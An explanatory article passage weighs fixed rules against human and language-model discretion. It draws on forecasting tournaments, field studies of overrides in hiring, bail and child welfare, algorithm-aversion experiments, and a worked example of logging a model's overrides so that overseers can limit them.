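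Metaculus enters its own bots, which did well for a long time with a fairly simple procedure. They search the news, run the same short prompt five times and combine the answers. The prompt includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. The best of these bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. More elaborate systems have begun to outperform them, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good one improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

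### Why larger teams of bots did worse

Averaging helps only if the individual forecasts are good enough. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The pattern was similar in the spring tournament, where the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did steadily worse until the decline leveled off at about 50 bots.

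A median reflects the typical member of a team, so a few excellent bots have little influence once hundreds of weaker ones join. Suppose ten strong bots and the professionals all give an event a 90% chance, while 264 weaker bots say 75%. The median of all the bots is 75%. If such events really do happen 90% of the time, the large team's average score is

0.9 × 100 × ln(0.75 / 0.90) + 0.1 × 100 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) = −7.2.

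The large team and the successful team both used a median, so mechanical combination does not explain why the large team failed. For the successful team, Metaculus first ranked the bots by their past results on other questions and kept only ten, which amounts to giving those ten equal weight and the rest none. Dawes's equal weights worked because experts had already chosen predictors worth including, but no one makes that selection in an open tournament.

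## Field studies of overrides: what happens when a decision maker may set a rule aside

Organizations that use a formula usually let a person override it, in the hope that the person will notice rare, decisive facts the formula leaves out. In a yes-or-no decision, this raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they override. Researchers have measured how well people use this power in hiring and bail decisions, and a software fault in Pennsylvania allowed a related test in child welfare.

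### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-center jobs. The firms had begun giving applicants an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red based on how earlier workers with similar answers had performed. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

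The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the typical worker spent the first few weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. The firms' locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting each pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number of such pairs possible. Suppose ten greens (higher-rated) and five yellows (lower-rated) apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of the eight remaining greens, which makes 8 pairs. Hiring three yellows would have passed over all ten greens and made 30 pairs, so the exception rate is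 8/30, or 27%. The average rate was 22%, which is a share of possible pairs rather than of hires.

Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose tenures were about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (90th percentile).

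The managers may have been looking for something other than loyalty, but workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive, at least among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour. A more serious problem is that the data do not include job offers, so hiring a yellow after all the greens had turned the job down would look like an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

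Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody assigned discretion at random, so the managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. Still, several comparisons suggest that many exceptions were mistakes. They caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled work.

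### Bail judges

Bail decisions are a cleaner test because the law gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple points system based on facts such as age and earlier convictions.

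The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge is good at assessing risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

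The other difficulty is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rotating schedule, which assigned similar defendants to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those cases and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group. The actual calculation was more complex, but several ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

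On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so they probably differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues tested this with a formula that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg did with psychologists. The skilled judges beat this formula, which suggests that they noticed something valid that the formula left out. The unskilled judges did worse than the formula, as did most of Goldberg's psychologists.

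In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Most judges had too few cases for a reliable individual score, so the researchers could estimate the share of skilled judges much better than they could tell which judges were skilled. This makes it hard to let only the skilled judges override the algorithm.

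Pressure to follow the algorithm did not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed.

### Child-welfare screeners

The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favorable to human judgment. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has used public records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool flags a case if the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged case.

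The county later discovered that database searches had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the families, so the tool had displayed some scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had treated the faulty ones differently.

After the tool arrived, the workers investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, compared with 58% of similar cases before, so they had not ignored it. But they overrode 34% of the flags they saw, and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault.

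Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they corrected noticeably only at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers opened a case for services in more than half of them, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

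The results do not show that the workers could beat a correctly calculated score, because the study mainly judged their decisions by that score, and because opening a case is itself a human decision. The workers also had an unusually good chance to catch these errors, since they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. A worker who saw a long history of earlier reports had good reason to distrust a low score.

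This may explain why the screeners, who were compensating for false inputs, did better than the hiring managers and most of the judges, who were second-guessing a rule that was working properly. Checking inputs is closer to collecting information than to combining it, and earlier studies found that people are relatively good at collecting information.

However, people do not catch every faulty recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which clerical errors had changed the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later analyzed the Allegheny data in a new version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They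 found a slight automation bias where rejecting the tool's advice required a supervisor's approval. Racial and economic disparities were smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced, but no smaller than before the county adopted it.

### Algorithm aversion

People may also reject a good rule because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people predicted either how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had left each US state. In every experiment, a statistical formula was more accurate on average than the people were. In predicting the students' performance, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.53 with the results, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions.

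Before making predictions for money, participants chose between the formula and a human forecaster, usually themselves. Those who had first watched the formula perform were less likely to choose it, even though most of those who could compare it with a human had seen it do better. Seeing the formula err lowered their confidence in it, while seeing larger human errors had little consistent effect on their confidence in the human.

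Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and note that others have cited the 2015 experiments too broadly. Those experiments are about seeing a formula err, but anyone who uses a forecasting formula for long enough will see that happen.

A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect formula. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a math test and told them that a formula was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the formula's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the formula.

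The amount of control participants had over the forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a second experiment, 47% chose the formula when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and was still 68% when the limit was 2.

These experiments give a good reason to let people adjust a rule slightly. People who dislike a rule may abandon it, so a small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting to keep them using it. This reason doesn't hold for language models, because ordinary code can enforce the rule. A language model's adjustment is therefore worth having only if it makes the answer more accurate or catches an error.

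### Language models that adjust a given forecast

The evidence on language models discussed so far is less direct than these field studies, and mixed. ForecastBench's models made the market price less accurate by adjusting it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with a base rate than without one. Seeing a fitted model's prediction helped Cedar slightly on one outcome but not on another. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor model improved slightly on an average of forecasts, but it could search for new facts first. As with people, adjustments seem more likely to help when they come from new information than from reweighing old information.

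These average effects over whole sets of questions do not show how often a model's individual departures from the formula were right, or whether the model can distinguish between good and bad reasons for departing. A better test would give a model the same cases with and without the formula's answer, prompt it for a reason for each change, and score the changes separately.

### Arguments about binding models to rules

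Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally relies on judgment rather than strict rules. It keeps some fixed prohibitions, mainly where a mistake could be grave or where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. The constitution covers conduct rather than grading or forecasting, but both reasons can apply to grading, especially when a judge's scores are used in training. The training experiments showed that a fixed rule is only a partial defense in that case.

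Recht accepts that formulas do better on average but warns about using them everywhere. Practitioners who keep deferring to an app may lose their expertise, and following rules all day is dull work that makes people complacent. A language model with frozen parameters does not lose skill through disuse, but the people who supervise it may become worse at recognizing a bad score if they only ever see final scores.

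In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that forecasting can be useful because it makes experts and decision makers think through what might happen, which they miss if a machine simply supplies the number. This is a reason for people to keep making some forecasts themselves, but it doesn't justify giving a language model more discretion over a formula.

Recht also objects that formulas require a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable facts, so organizations may reshape their decisions to fit. Language models weaken this objection somewhat, because they can turn a letter or a conversation into inputs for a formula. But if a rubric includes only qualities that are easy to list, the formula will miss the others no matter how well the model reads. Someone has to notice what the rubric leaves out, and one way to do that is to review a record of overrides.

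Meehl demanded a count of how often clinicians' exceptions to a rule prove right. By that standard, anyone with a good enough record may override a rule, but the burden of proof is on the person or model that wants to depart from it.

### Four ways to limit discretion

An overseer can give a model more or less freedom to depart from a rule.

1. **Rule only.** Code applies the rule, and the model at most supplies inputs. This prevents bad overrides but also lets faulty inputs through, as in Allegheny County, unless someone checks them separately.
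2. **Overrides for listed reasons.** The model may replace the rule's answer only for a reason on a fixed list, such as a false input. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had something similar for pretrial officers, who could recommend an override in specific situations with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention, so a list of reasons may push decisions in one direction.
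3. **Bounded adjustment.** The model may move the rule's answer, but only by a set amount or in a set number of cases. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people with such a limit were about as satisfied as those without one, and they forecast more accurately after receiving feedback.
4. **Judgment with the rule shown.** The model sees the rule's answer and decides for itself. The hiring managers and judges worked this way, and so do most language models that receive a statistical forecast in their prompt.

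Showing decision makers a rule's recommendation can influence them even when they are free to set it aside. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The influence may depend on the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle.

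To see how the designs differ, suppose a rule gives an event a 30% chance and a language model's forecast would be 60%. The table shows how much each design raises the expected Brier score above that of forecasting the true probability.

| Design | Forecast | Penalty if 30% is right | Penalty if 60% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Listed reasons, and the model has none | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
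| Listed reasons, and the model has one | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Adjustment of at most 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Judgment with the rule shown | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 |

Now suppose that in disagreements like this, the model is right in a share w of cases and the rule is right in the rest. The expected penalty is 0.09w for the rule, 0.09(1 − w) for free judgment, and

0.01(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.01 + 0.03w

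for the bounded adjustment. The bounded adjustment has the lowest penalty of the three if w is between one-sixth and two-thirds. Below that range it is better to keep the rule's answer, and above it, to accept the model's.

Limiting how far a model can adjust a rule's forecast is therefore sensible when nobody yet knows how good the model's overrides are. But the limit works badly when an unusual fact makes the rule's forecast very wrong. If a rule gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies, and he has just broken his leg, lowering the forecast to 80% hardly helps. An overseer could allow small adjustments for any reason and large ones only for listed reasons.

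### A worked override log

An overseer can log a model's overrides to find out whether it should have more freedom to override the rule. Each entry should contain the rule's answer, the model's answer and a reason chosen from a fixed list, all written before anyone knows which answer is right.

Suppose a rule passes or fails 1,000 pieces of work, and a language model that may override the rule does so 60 times. In one case, the rule fails a report because a program found no date in it. The report gives the date in words, so the model changes the verdict to a pass and records "false input" as the reason. An expert who has not seen either verdict later passes the report, so the override counts as right.

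| Reason for the override | Overrides | Model right | Rule right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule used a false input | 20 | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| The rule leaves out an important fact | 16 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| The case seems unusual | 24 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| All reasons | 60 | 33 | 27 | +6 |

The model was right in 33 of 60 overrides (55%), just above the break-even point, for a net gain of six correct verdicts. But a model whose overrides were no better than coin flips would be right at least 33 times in 60 about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence for keeping its general permission to override.

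The breakdown by reason is more useful. Overrides for false inputs were right in 16 of 20 cases, a record that coin flips would match or beat only 0.6% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence, even allowing for the table's testing three reasons. Overrides of cases that merely seemed unusual did more harm than good. The overseer could allow overrides for false inputs, stop those for unusual cases and keep collecting data on missing facts. The overseer should then check this choice on a second batch of cases, because the best category in any one log may look good partly by luck.

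The log can also help improve the rule. If the program keeps missing dates written in words, someone can fix the program, and the model will have fewer errors to catch. If the same missing fact keeps justifying overrides, the rule should probably include it.

If a model's overrides are right 60% of the time, such a test needs about 150 of them to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the rate is above one half. Few judges or managers make that many comparable decisions in a short time, but a language model that grades thousands of answers a day could reach that number quickly. A new version of the model may behave differently, so it should have to pass the test again before it is allowed to override the rule.

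For probability forecasts, the overseer can compare the Brier scores of the original and changed forecasts on the questions where the model made a change. The outcome usually becomes known whichever forecast the overseer used. In hiring or bail decisions, however, nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have worked or what a detained defendant would have done if released. Where it is safe and fair, the overseer can let the rule's answer stand in a random sample of the cases the model wanted to override. Without such a sample, the log will lack many of the outcomes that would show whether the model was wrong.
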